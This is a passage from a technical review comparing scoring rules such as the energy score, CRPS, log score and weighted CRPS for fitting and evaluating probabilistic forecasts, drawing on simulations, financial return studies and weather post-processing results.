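The energy score is strictly proper, so it identifies the correlation. With β = 1 and two outcomes, it equals π/2 times the average CRPS over all weighted sums u₁y₁ + u₂y₂ with u₁² + u₂² = 1. Some of these sums depend strongly on the correlation, but others, including each outcome by itself, do not depend on it, so averaging weakens the correlation's effect on the score.

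In *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, Pinson and Tastu (2013) measured how weakly the energy score responds to errors in dependence. They took two normal variables with correlation 1 and a forecast with the right means and variances but correlation 0. This severe error raises the expected score from 0.798 to 0.857, or by 7.4%. As the number of variables grows, the percentage increase levels off below 15%. A milder error, forecasting a correlation of 0.4 when the truth is 0.8, raises the score by under 2%. Pinson and Tastu concluded that the energy score may hardly be able to distinguish forecasts with different dependence, and their result made many forecasters wary of it.

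Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeated the experiment with 512 forecasts of 16,384 draws each. They too found a small percentage change in the energy score. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by about 25%, and the Dawid-Sebastiani score by about 175%. (For normal forecasts, the Dawid-Sebastiani score is twice the log score, apart from a constant.) But they came to a different view, arguing that percentage change is the wrong measure of how well a score distinguishes between forecasts.

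The Dawid-Sebastiani score shows that their objection is right. Its expected value for a perfect forecast is log(1 − r²) + 2, which is zero when the correlation r is 0.93, so any error there is an infinite percentage increase. Ziel and Berk instead divided the average difference in score by its standard error, as in the Diebold-Mariano test. With a true correlation of 0, the energy score gave a test statistic of about 4 or more once the forecast correlation reached 0.4 or −0.5, which is strong evidence from 512 cases. They had also designed a new score to be more sensitive to dependence. In the earlier example its percentage change was 12%, more than double that of the energy score, but its test statistics were smaller.

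For fitting, scores should be compared by relative efficiency. For two normal variables with known means and variances and a true correlation of zero, the energy score has curvature K = √π/32 ≈ 0.055 and gradient variance J ≈ 0.0038. The Fisher information is 1, so the efficiency K²/J is 0.81. The table gives the efficiencies of other scores, calculated the same way, beside the percentage changes. The 32% figure follows from the formula for the expected CRPS of a normal forecast, and the other percentages are Ziel and Berk's.

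| Score | Increase, true −0.8, forecast 0.3 | Efficiency for r at zero correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate CRPS values, added | 0% | 0 |
| CRPS-Sum | 32% | 0.40 |
| Variogram score, p = 1 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Energy score | 5% | 0.81 |
| Dawid-Sebastiani | 175% | 1 |

Of the scores that depend on r, the energy score has by far the smallest percentage change, but it estimates r almost twice as precisely as the variogram score. The variogram score does better when outcomes move together, with an efficiency of 0.87 at a correlation of 0.8 but only 0.01 at −0.8, where the difference between the outcomes carries almost no information about r. The CRPS-Sum has the opposite pattern. As this would suggest, Koochali and colleagues found that it hardly changes with the forecast correlation when the true correlation is positive.

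The energy score can still be a problem, because its efficiency of 0.81 assumes a correct model. Fitting a misspecified model means trading errors in the correlation against errors elsewhere. When the correlation is near zero, an error of 0.1 in r raises the expected energy score only an eighth as much as an error of 0.1 standard deviations in one of the means, whereas the two errors worsen the expected log score equally. When the model is misspecified, minimizing the energy score will therefore tend to reduce other errors by making the correlation less accurate.

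Sampling noise in the score can also easily hide the effect of the correlation when there are few draws per forecast, and more draws take more computation. Pinson and Tastu describe a wind-power problem with 645 variables in which computing the average energy score over a year of hourly forecasts took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores, even with only ten draws per forecast.

### The far tail

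No proper score can guarantee that a forecast with nearly the best possible average has the right tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove this with a simple construction. Let G be the true distribution and F any distribution with a heavier tail, and mix a little of F into the truth:

F_λ = λF + (1 − λ)G.

However small λ is, far enough out nearly all the remaining probability comes from F, so the mixture has the wrong tail. Now suppose for a moment that outcomes come from F_λ. A share λ of them come from F and the rest from G, which gives

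S(F_λ, F_λ) = λ S(F_λ, F) + (1 − λ) S(F_λ, G).

Propriety implies that S(F_λ, F_λ) is at most S(G, F_λ), and that S(F_λ, F) is at least S(F, F). Substituting both and rearranging leaves

S(F_λ, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) · [ S(G, F) − S(F, F) ].

The bracketed expression does not depend on λ, so if it is finite, the forecast's disadvantage goes to zero as λ does, even though its tail stays wrong.

Suppose the truth is a standard normal distribution, F is a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the mixture gives F a weight of λ = 0.001. The mixture's density is never less than 0.999 times the true density, so its expected log score is at most about 0.001 too high. Its CRPS divergence is a millionth of F's, because its cumulative distribution is only λ times as far from the true one as F's is, and the CRPS squares that gap. But the mixture has infinite variance, and it gives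 an outcome beyond ±10 a probability of about 1 in 100,000, when the true probability is less than 1 in 10²².

Asking only for a number that describes the tail, such as its rate of decay, does not help. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no penalty has its lowest average at the true value of such a number for every distribution. If a mixture gives weight λ to a heavy-tailed distribution and the rest to a light-tailed one, the true value jumps from the light tail's to the heavy tail's as soon as λ rises above zero. The average penalty for any fixed answer changes smoothly with λ, so if the light tail's value has the lower average penalty at λ = 0, it still does when λ is small enough, even though the heavy tail's value is then correct.

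The theorem allows a very wide class of distributions, but a parametric model restricts the choice. If every forecast has to be a Student t, the mixture above is not available, and a strictly proper score does identify the degrees of freedom. The estimate then comes mostly from ordinary outcomes, so it describes the tail only if the same Student t fits both ordinary and extreme outcomes. Brehmer and Strokorb also point out that users often need something less extreme than the limiting tail, such as a high quantile, which scores can assess. Even so, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that judging forecasts of rare events can take a large sample.

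### Weighted scores

Forecasters who care about gales or floods can give those outcomes more weight. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this inside the integral:

weighted CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² w(x) dx.

A common choice sets w to 1 above a threshold t and to 0 below it. The equivalent for the log score is the censored likelihood score, which is −log f(y) if the outcome y is above t and −log F(t) otherwise.

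Both scores are proper but not strictly proper, because they depend on the forecast only through its distribution above t, including the total probability there. For a wind threshold of 12.5 metres per second, a forecast of near calm and a forecast of a stiff breeze get the same score every day if they agree about speeds above 12.5. A flexible model trained on such a score alone can therefore distribute the probability below the threshold in any way without changing its score.

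A normal model has less freedom, since the part of its curve above t determines its mean and standard deviation. But a censored-likelihood fit estimates them imprecisely. When t is the 97.5th percentile, it needs about 140 times as much data as ordinary likelihood to estimate the mean equally well, and about 65 times as much for the standard deviation, based on the Fisher information.

The usual solution is to add the weighted score to the ordinary one. The sum CRPS + γ × weighted CRPS is itself a weighted CRPS, with weight 1 below the threshold and 1 + γ above it, so it is strictly proper whenever the CRPS is. In earlier work, Wessel and other researchers trained statistical corrections of weather forecasts on weighted scores. Wessel and colleagues say this tended to improve forecasts in the region of interest but make them worse overall.

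### Training for calibrated extremes

Wessel and colleagues then tested two additions to CRPS training, the weighted CRPS and a direct penalty for miscalibrated tails. A forecaster is tail calibrated at a threshold if the average forecast probability of exceeding it matches the observed frequency and if the forecasts also get the distribution of sizes right among the outcomes that exceed it. The penalty measures the departure from both conditions together. It is zero for the true conditional distribution, so adding it does no harm in the limit if the model is correct, even though it does not come from a proper scoring rule.

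They forecast wind speed three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations, starting from the Met Office's global ensemble. The training data ran from April 2019 to December 2020 and the test data from January 2021 to March 2022. The threshold was 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5th percentile. They used a linear model and a neural network that both output a truncated normal distribution, and a generative network that outputs samples. The table gives the percentage improvement over training on the CRPS alone when γ = 5. Negative numbers indicate deterioration.

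| Model | Addition to the CRPS | CRPS | Weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | −0.09 | 0.12 | −14 | 45 |
| Linear | Tail penalty | −4.77 | −1.16 | −187 | 65 |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | −0.11 | 0.28 | 10 | 49 |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −0.12 | −0.73 | −16 | 2 |
| Generative | Weighted CRPS | −0.15 | 0.43 | 1 | 49 |
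| Generative | Tail penalty | −0.98 | −2.03 | −42 | 57 |

The weighted CRPS seems to offer a much better trade-off here. It removed nearly half of the tail miscalibration in all three models and raised the ordinary CRPS by no more than 0.15%. The tail penalty reduced tail miscalibration more in two of the models but did more harm elsewhere. The 187% increase is less serious than it sounds, because the linear model was well calibrated overall to begin with, and in absolute terms its calibration improved more in the tails than it worsened elsewhere. The two additions are on different scales, so the same γ does not give them the same strength.

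Training on the CRPS alone left the model's calibration in the tails undetermined, even though a truncated normal has only two parameters for each forecast. Wessel and colleagues trained the neural network this way 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the random order of training. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration ranged from reasonable to badly off. Both additions made the 100 versions much more alike.

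### A flat direction: the shape of an extreme value distribution

The generalised extreme value distribution shows the same weakness in a model with only three parameters. Its cumulative distribution function is

F(y) = exp( −(1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ) ),

with location μ, scale σ and shape ξ. A negative shape gives the distribution an upper limit, and a positive one gives it a heavy upper tail. Small changes in ξ barely alter the middle of the distribution.

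Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, fitted this distribution to 3,104 daily peak wind speeds from Valkenburg in the Netherlands, once by likelihood and once by CRPS. They then mapped each average score while varying two parameters at a time within three standard errors of the likelihood estimate. The CRPS had a less sharp minimum along ξ than the likelihood did. It also had a more pronounced diagonal valley, along which a rise in one parameter offsets a fall in another. The two fits differed by less than two standard errors in every parameter, and on held-out years they had the same CRPS (2.48) and log score (2.85) to two decimals.

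Fitting by likelihood also leaves the shape uncertain. In a version of the model with a seasonal cycle, the likelihood estimate of ξ was −0.022 with a standard error of 0.014. The usual 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to just above zero, so it remains unclear whether peak winds have an upper limit. Over that interval, the speed that the wind exceeds on one day in 10,000 ranges from 7.4σ to 9.4σ above μ. That difference would matter to an engineer designing a bridge, but it hardly affects the average score.

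Flat surfaces are also hard to search. Standard optimisers became less stable as Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir added covariates, so they switched to simulated annealing, a slower method that makes random moves and sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a poor region.

### What to check in a fitted model

If the score does not depend on some combination of parameters, the curvature matrix K has an eigenvalue of zero. A small positive eigenvalue is harder to interpret, because it depends on the units of the parameters and of the score. The sandwich standard errors are more informative because they account for the noise in the gradient.

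Standard errors rely on the score being roughly quadratic around its minimum, which is a poor approximation in a long curved valley. A profile score avoids this assumption. To compute one, the analyst fixes the parameter of interest at each of a range of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the lowest average score. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir's maps instead hold the third parameter fixed, and a profile would be flatter wherever that parameter can compensate. To judge whether a rise in the profile is more than noise, the analyst can calculate the difference in score between two fits for each case and compare the average difference with its standard error, as in the Diebold-Mariano test.

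For neural networks, neither check is very practical, and K always has many eigenvalues near zero because different weights can produce the same forecasts. Training the model several times from different starting points and comparing the forecasts is more useful. The comparison should include the quantities users need, such as the chance of a gale or of high demand in both cities at once. If these vary a lot between runs with nearly equal scores, the training loss has not determined them. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the loss has determined them, because a shared architecture or starting value can also produce agreement. For example, a standard deviation fitted by squared error agrees perfectly across runs that start from the same value.

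Computing a second score on held-out data can expose problems that the training score doesn't show. In *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse*, Dumbre and Dube (2026) trained a network to predict four properties of particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, and continued for 62 passes through the data after the best one. On validation data, the log score got 1.53% worse, while the CRPS got only 0.18% worse. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the log score has no natural zero and was computed for the four properties jointly, while the CRPS was computed for each property separately and then averaged. Still, someone watching only the CRPS could easily have missed the overfitting.

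The second score has to depend on the feature in question. Replacing the CRPS with separate log scores for each outcome would still not test the correlations, which requires a joint log score, the energy score or the variogram score. If the check fails, more data of the same kind will help with a nearly flat direction. An exactly flat direction instead requires a different loss or a value for the parameter from another source.

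## Evidence from simulations

In a simulation, the researcher generates the outcomes from a known distribution, and so can compare each fit with the truth and control how wrong the model is. The drawback is that the researcher also chooses the kind of error. For example, a simulation can show that the scoring rule matters a great deal when returns have heavy tails, but not how heavy the tails of real returns are.

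### A correct normal model

Jordan and colleagues tested the simplest case. They drew 1,000 samples of 500 observations from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 2, then estimated both parameters from each sample, once by CRPS and once by likelihood. The efficiency formulas given earlier predict these standard errors:

| Parameter | CRPS fit | Likelihood fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.092 | 0.089 |
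| Standard deviation | 0.070 | 0.063 |

The simulated estimates agree with this, as far as one can tell from boxplots. Estimates from both methods centre on the true values, and those of the mean look equally scattered. For the standard deviation, the likelihood estimates vary slightly less, as expected if the CRPS standard error is 11% larger.

### Heavy-tailed returns

Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, asked what happens when the model is wrong. They simulated financial returns, which tend to have calm and volatile periods. Their forecasting model, known as ARCH(1), gives the next return a normal distribution with a constant mean θ₁ and a variance that depends on the latest return:

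variance = θ₂ + θ₃ (latest return − θ₁)².

They fitted this model separately by each of six scores: the log score, the CRPS and four versions of the censored likelihood score, which focus on the lowest 10%, lowest 20%, highest 20% or highest 10% of returns. Starting with a fit to 1,000 returns, they forecast the next return, added its actual value to the training data and refitted the model, repeating this for 5,000 forecasts. They then judged every fit by all six scores.

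Martin and colleagues call a fit coherent if no other fit beats it on new data, as measured by the score it was trained on, and strictly coherent if it beats all the others. As explained earlier, every fit is coherent given unlimited data from an unchanging process. The simulations test how well this holds in samples of realistic size.

When the ARCH(1) model was correct, the choice of score hardly mattered. The average log score was 1.510 for the likelihood and CRPS fits and at most 1.518 for the others. (Lower scores are better here, because the signs are reversed from those in the paper.) Martin and colleagues then simulated data that violated the model in two ways. The true variance also depended on the previous day's variance, as in the GARCH(1,1) model, and the random shocks came from a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has very heavy tails.

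| Fitted by | Log score | CRPS | Lowest 10% score | Highest 10% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (likelihood) | 2.335 | 1.248 | 0.568 | 0.574 |
| CRPS | 2.452 | 1.233 | 0.625 | 0.654 |
| Lowest 10% score | 2.752 | 2.120 | 0.520 | 0.960 |
| Highest 10% score | 2.736 | 2.093 | 0.957 | 0.513 |

Each fit now performs best on the score used to fit it. The CRPS fit's advantage on the CRPS is only 1.2%, while its log score is 0.117 worse than the likelihood fit's. The tail-focused fits do much better in the tail they target, but their CRPS is about 70% higher than the CRPS fit's.

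*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) helps explain why likelihood and the CRPS disagree. For normal forecasts, the log score penalises understating the standard deviation by a given factor more than overstating it by the same factor, and the CRPS does the opposite. If the true standard deviation is 1, forecasting 0.5 raises the expected log score by 0.81 and forecasting 2 raises it by 0.32, while the expected CRPS rises by 0.05 and 0.09. With heavy-tailed data, the CRPS fit is narrower than the likelihood fit, so each fit errs in the direction that the other score penalises more.

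The differences shrink quickly as the tails get lighter. With 10 degrees of freedom, the CRPS fit's advantage on the CRPS falls from 0.015 to 0.001, and the lower-tail fit's advantage over likelihood in its own tail falls from 0.048 to 0.003. With 30 degrees of freedom, both nearly vanish, even though the model is still wrong because it ignores the previous day's variance. That mistake apparently hurts all six fits about equally, so misspecification alone is not a reason to expect much from fitting a model by the same score used to evaluate it.

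### Fixing the mean

Martin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the model's mean fixed at zero, its true value. This removed almost all the benefit of focusing on a tail. With 3 degrees of freedom, the lower-tail fit scored 0.565 on the lowest 10% of returns, compared with 0.568 for likelihood. The upper-tail fits scored 0.564 on the same returns, marginally better than the lower-tail fit. The CRPS fit kept its small advantage on the CRPS.

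Their explanation is that a model with a fixed mean cannot shift towards extreme outcomes. A simplified example without changes in volatility shows why a tail-focused fit needs to shift. Suppose returns are heavy-tailed with standard deviation 1, and 10% of them fall below −0.95. The tail of a normal distribution with standard deviation 2 falls off more slowly than that of one with standard deviation 1, which suits the extreme returns. But when centred on zero, it puts 32% of its probability below −0.95. Moving the centre up to 1.6 brings this back to 10%. A good fit to the lower tail therefore needs both a large standard deviation and a mean that is much too high. With the mean fixed, the fitted standard deviation is a compromise between matching the tail's total probability and matching its shape, and the result is close to the likelihood fit.

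The upper-tail fits do surprisingly well because the simulated returns and the fixed-mean model are both symmetric around zero. The lower-tail and upper-tail scores therefore have the same target parameters, and the fits differ only because of sampling noise.

Martin and colleagues describe the fixed-mean model as incompatible with the data. But the more flexible model forecasts one tail well only by getting the rest of the distribution badly wrong. That may suit a risk manager who only needs to know the probability of a large loss. Anyone who also uses the forecast mean would be better off with a heavier-tailed model.

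### How many forecasts it takes to see a difference

Even a real advantage can be hard to detect. Martin and colleagues calculated how many new forecasts are needed before the difference between two fits becomes statistically significant at the 5% level. With 3 degrees of freedom and a free mean, about 20 were enough to distinguish the lower-tail fit from the upper-tail fit. Detecting the likelihood fit's advantage over the tail-focused fits on the log score took 100 to 200, while detecting a tail-focused fit's advantage over the likelihood fit in the tail it targets took more than 1,500, or about six years of trading days.

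With 30 degrees of freedom, no reasonable number of forecasts would be enough to detect the advantage of the upper-tail fit over the likelihood fit. With the mean fixed, 5,000 forecasts were too few to detect a difference in any comparison. In such cases, Martin and colleagues see little reason to use a matched score if it takes longer to compute.

### Combinations of forecasts

Forecasters often combine models by taking a weighted average of their distributions. Martin and colleagues simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous shock, then combined three simple normal models, none of them correct. They fitted each model on 1,000 observations and chose the weights on the next 50, using the same score for both.

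When the shocks were normal or came from a Student t distribution with 5, 10 or 30 degrees of freedom, the likelihood fit was best on all six scores. The tail-focused fits had an advantage only when the shocks were skewed. For the highest 10% of outcomes, for example, the matched fit scored better than likelihood (0.191 against 0.207). Martin and colleagues suggest that a combination is flexible enough to imitate heavy tails, which leaves less error for a matched score to compensate for, and that likelihood then ranks first because it is more precise.

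The CRPS results for these combinations are less trustworthy. With normal shocks, the reported average CRPS is 0.500 for the likelihood fit and 0.529 for the CRPS fit. Because the shocks have standard deviation 1, even the true model has an expected CRPS of 0.564. Chance cannot plausibly explain averages so far below that over 5,000 forecasts, and a numerical error in the CRPS calculation seems more likely. The comparison between likelihood and the tail-focused fits does not depend on that calculation.

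Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, prove that with the two-step method, nearly all the random variation in a combination's performance in large samples comes from estimating the separate models rather than the weights. This is because the combined score is flat around the best weights, so small errors in them barely change it, but it is generally not flat in the models' own parameters, which the first step chose to make each model good by itself. Estimating the models and weights together removes this problem, and it gave more accurate and less variable forecasts in their simulations and on S&P 500 returns. Baran and Lerch's likelihood fit of a wind-speed mixture, described earlier, had the same advantage over their two-step CRPS fit.

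### Stock market returns

Martin and colleagues also used daily returns on the S&P 500 and an index of emerging markets from January 2000 to May 2020. They used the first 1,500 days for the initial fit and forecast the rest, a period that includes the financial crisis and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared a normal distribution with constant variance, a GARCH model with normal shocks, a model with random volatility and sudden jumps, and a combination of all three. They dropped the CRPS and added the quantile loss at the 5% and 10% levels. The table gives the scores for the lowest 10% of returns.

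| Model | S&P 500, likelihood fit | S&P 500, lower-tail fit | Emerging markets, likelihood fit | Emerging markets, lower-tail fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 0.475 | 0.403 | 0.518 | 0.450 |
| GARCH | 0.359 | 0.337 | 0.400 | 0.383 |
| Volatility with jumps | 0.414 | 0.413 | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| Combination | 0.366 | 0.348 | 0.410 | 0.392 |

Fitting a model with the same score used to evaluate it usually improves that score, most of all for the crudest model, but choosing a better model helps more. On the S&P 500, replacing constant variance with GARCH improves the score by 0.116 when both models are fitted by likelihood, while keeping constant variance and fitting by the tail score instead improves it by 0.072. The jump model gains nothing from matching the scores on the S&P 500 and does slightly worse on emerging markets.

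Fitting by a score that concentrates on the relevant tail can give worse forecasts of that tail than fitting by likelihood. For the GARCH model on the S&P 500, the 5% quantile loss was 0.129 after fitting by that loss, 0.156 after fitting by likelihood, and 0.288 after fitting by the censored likelihood score for the lowest 10% of returns.

### When matching starts to pay

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) gives the same rule for decisions as Hansen and Dumitrescu's results do for forecasts. With enough data, likelihood does better if the model is correct, and direct fitting does better if it is wrong. Taken literally, this rule implies, implausibly, that the slightest misspecification would change the ranking. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues,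 2025) derives results for finite samples in which the change is gradual. Direct fitting makes large losses less likely when the model is clearly wrong, and likelihood makes them less likely when the model is nearly right. In one example, a shop pays one cost for each unsold item and another for each item it is short. The total cost is a quantile loss apart from its scale, so the best order is a quantile of demand.

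Simulations show a similar gradual change. *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019), by Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier, uses a Bayesian form of minimum score estimation similar to that of Giummolè and colleagues. The simulated returns are skewed, and the training sample grows from 500 to 2,499 observations. These samples were large enough for most of the matched fits to score best. On the highest 10% of returns, the matched fit improved on likelihood by 0.035 with an ARCH model, 0.040 with a GARCH model and 0.004 with a mixture. Matching the CRPS never improved the score by more than 0.001.

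Fitting the ARCH model to one tail made its forecasts of the other tail much worse. When it was fitted to the highest 10% of returns, its score for the lowest 10% was 1.42, compared with 0.41 when it was fitted by likelihood. The mixture showed almost no such harm. It is closer to the true process, but it also had only one free parameter, the weight on its two components, so no scoring rule could have changed its forecasts very much. The experiment cannot show which of these explains the difference.

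*Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction* (2021) repeats the comparison with a GARCH model, 5,000 forecasts and at least 1,000 training observations. When the model was correct, the likelihood and CRPS fits both had a CRPS of 0.1438. In a second set of data, falls in price tended to coincide with high volatility, a pattern the model could not represent. Each of the seven fits then did best on the score used to fit it, but the margins varied widely. Fitting by CRPS improved the CRPS from 0.2313 to 0.2300, or 0.6%, while fitting by the interval score improved that score from 2.35 to 2.20, or 6%. The interval score is the width of a 95% forecast interval plus 40 times the distance of any miss outside it. In a third set, the interval-score fit had a slightly worse interval score than the likelihood fit.

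Training with a score that emphasizes rare events requires more data. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) tests this by training models on random groups of UK weather stations, once with the CRPS and once with a threshold-weighted CRPS. The weighted training improved the weighted score consistently only when the group was large enough, and it needed more stations for a threshold at the 90th percentile than at the 80th. It brought little benefit at single stations, where 21 months of daily data include only about 64 days above the station's 90th percentile.

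To show the effect of the weighting, the same paper simulates 1,000 values from a mixture of a normal distribution, whose mean sets the position of the ordinary outcomes, and a generalised Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter sets how heavy the tail is. When both parameters were unknown, the CRPS identified the mean clearly but not the shape parameter, and the CRPS restricted to values above the 90th percentile did the reverse. When the mean was fixed at its true value, both scores identified the shape parameter. So the ordinary CRPS does depend on the tail, but small changes in the mean easily hide the effect.

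### Spatial data

Using the CRPS can lose far more precision than it did in Jordan and colleagues' experiment. *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) simulates values at 435 linked locations, such as temperatures across a region. The method avoids computing the full likelihood by predicting the value at each location from the values at all the others and averaging the scores of these predictions. Each of the 300 data sets contains ten independent simulations of all 435 locations.

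For one of the two parameters, the calculated standard error is 0.44 for full likelihood, 0.47 for the log score of the separate predictions, 0.64 for the scaled CRPS and 2.2 for the CRPS. These figures imply that the CRPS would need about 25 times as much data as full likelihood to be as precise. One possible reason is that the hardest locations to predict dominate the average CRPS, as the isolated stations did in Bolin and Wallin's example. The exact ratio is doubtful, though, because the same calculation for the other parameter makes the separate log scores more precise than full likelihood, which large-sample theory rules out. In the simulations, the likelihood estimates did vary least.

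The ranking changed when the data contained outliers. In a field with standard deviation 1, one value in some or all of the ten copies was replaced with its absolute value plus 5. The estimates from the two methods based on the log score moved furthest from the true parameters. The CRPS estimates moved less, and those from a robust version of the CRPS that limits the effect of large distances moved least. On clean data, however, the robust version had the largest standard errors.

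### A better score with worse calibration

Most of these experiments judge a fit by its average score, which can improve while the fit's probabilities become less reliable. Wessel and colleagues constructed an example with two imperfect forecasts of a normal outcome. The first mixes the true distribution equally with a copy shifted up or down at random, and is calibrated overall but not for extreme outcomes. The second is correct above its centre and too wide below it, so it is calibrated for high extremes but not overall.

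Wessel and colleagues combined the two forecasts and chose the weight by likelihood, using 100,000 simulated outcomes. The best combination gave the first forecast a weight of 0.72. Its log score was 1.52, compared with 1.53 and 1.58 for the separate forecasts, but the combination was not calibrated either overall or for extremes. Adding a penalty for overall miscalibration moved the weight towards 1. A weight of 1 gives the first forecast alone, which is calibrated overall and has a log score only 0.01 worse than the best combination. Adding a penalty for miscalibrated extremes or the censored likelihood score moved the weight towards 0.

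## Evidence from refitting statistical weather forecasts

Meteorologists have fitted the same small regressions to real data by both CRPS and likelihood, then compared the forecasts on days not used for fitting. Because the data are real, the researchers do not control how wrong the model is.

### Post-processing

A numerical weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and steps it forward in time. Both the estimate and the model are imperfect, so weather services run the model several times from slightly different starting conditions to get an ensemble of forecasts. The members usually lie too close together and often share a bias. *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (Baran and Lerch, 2014) gives an example in which a 50-member ensemble predicted the next day's maximum wind speed at 228 German stations. The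 observed speed should have fallen between the lowest and highest members 96% of the time, but it fell there only 43% of the time.

Statistical post-processing corrects such errors with a regression fitted to past forecasts and observations. In the version that Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, the forecast distribution is normal with

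mean = a + b₁X₁ + … + b_mX_m and variance = c + dS²,

where X₁ to X_m are the ensemble members and S² is their variance. The coefficients a and b remove the bias and give more weight to the more useful members, while c and d set the spread. On the German wind data, a similar regression with a truncated normal distribution reduced the CRPS from 1.263 to 1.045 metres per second.

These regressions have few parameters, and both scores have a formula, so researchers can change the loss while keeping everything else the same. But the results provide less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The German data include 83,220 test forecasts, but they come from only 365 days, and stations on the same day share the same weather. If the score differences at any two stations on one day had a correlation of 0.1, those forecasts would provide about as much evidence as 3,500 independent ones. In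 their later paper on combining distributions, Baran and Lerch allow for this by resampling whole blocks of consecutive days, with all stations together. Another limitation is that researchers choose the family of distributions beforehand, and a loss that does better with one family may not do better with another.

### The first comparison

Gneiting and colleagues used the five-member Pacific Northwest ensemble from the sea-level pressure example at the start. They forecast pressure and temperature two days ahead, refitting the model each day on the 40 most recent days with data. The test covered 39 days between 24 April and 30 June 2000.

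| | Pressure, likelihood fit | Pressure, CRPS fit | Temperature, likelihood fit | Temperature, CRPS fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.394 | 1.393 | 1.615 | 1.606 |
| Log score | 2.327 | 2.326 | 2.490 | 2.487 |
| Outcomes inside the 66.7% interval | 68.1% | 65.9% | 72.7% | 68.6% |
| Average width of that interval | 4.92 | 4.71 | 5.92 | 5.43 |

Gneiting and colleagues concluded that the CRPS fit was clearly better, because its forecasts were sharper and better calibrated. For temperature, calibration improved substantially. But fitting by CRPS instead of likelihood lowered the CRPS only slightly, by less than 0.1% for pressure and 0.6% for temperature. Post-processing itself lowered the CRPS for pressure by 16%, compared with an ensemble whose members were corrected only for bias.

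Surprisingly, the likelihood fit also had the worse log score. For pressure, the change of season may partly explain this. The estimates of c fell towards the end of the test period, which suggests that forecast errors were getting smaller. A fit to the previous 40 days would then overstate the spread, and this would affect the narrower CRPS fit less. Chance could also explain such a small difference over 39 days from a single spring.

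Fitting by likelihood made the pressure intervals only 4% wider than fitting by the CRPS did, compared with almost 50% in the earlier example. The earlier model only rescaled the ensemble's spread, whereas the pressure model includes a constant c that keeps the forecast from becoming very narrow when the five runs nearly coincide. In most of the pressure fits, d was close to zero and the variance came almost entirely from c. Both models use a normal distribution, so the better variance formula apparently removed most of the difference between the two fitting methods.

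Minimum CRPS fitting soon became the usual practice in this field and remains so. *Clustering-based spatial interpolation of parametric post-processing models* (2024) fits its regressions this way, and *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes the CRPS as one of the most commonly used scores for the purpose. The comparisons below date from 2012 to 2018 and concern small regressions, not the neural networks that have since become common.

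### Peak winds

The flat shape parameter in Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir's extreme value model came from a fit without covariates. They also tried a model with five covariates, including mean wind speed and air pressure, all measured at the same station on the same day. This model therefore estimated the day's strongest gust from other observations instead of forecasting it from an ensemble. They left out one year at a time for testing.

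The covariates reduced the CRPS from 2.48 metres per second to 0.80 with likelihood fitting and 0.79 with CRPS fitting. The log scores were 1.71 and 1.72, respectively. Each fit was better on the score it was fitted to optimize, but only by 0.01, and the standard errors of the scores were between 0.01 and 0.03.

The CRPS fit was again sharper, with an average standard deviation of 1.43 metres per second compared with 1.51 for the likelihood fit. Its narrower forecasts showed no sign of doing worse in storms. For gusts reaching 25 metres per second, the Brier score was 0.0039 for the CRPS fit and 0.0041 for the likelihood fit. The quantile loss at the 99% level was 0.056 for the CRPS fit and 0.057 for the likelihood fit. These differences are too small to show that the CRPS fit was better for extremes. Both fits underestimated the most extreme 1% of gusts relative to the forecast, but only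 on days without strong average winds, when a damaging gust is unlikely.

### When the distribution and the loss change together

In *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, Lerch and Thorarinsdottir (2013) compared a truncated normal distribution with the extreme value distribution on the German wind data. They fitted the truncated normal by CRPS and the extreme value distribution by likelihood, which they found more parsimonious and numerically stable. They gave no scores for fitting the extreme value distribution by CRPS, so their choice is evidence about ease of fitting but not about which loss gives better forecasts.

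Baran and Lerch (2014) followed the same practice and added a log-normal distribution, which they also fitted by CRPS. The table shows the average CRPS on three wind data sets.

| Data | Truncated normal, CRPS fit | Log-normal, CRPS fit | Extreme value, likelihood fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western United States | 1.114 | 1.114 | 1.100 |
| Germany | 1.045 | 1.037 | 1.034 |
| Hungary | 0.738 | 0.741 | 0.737 |

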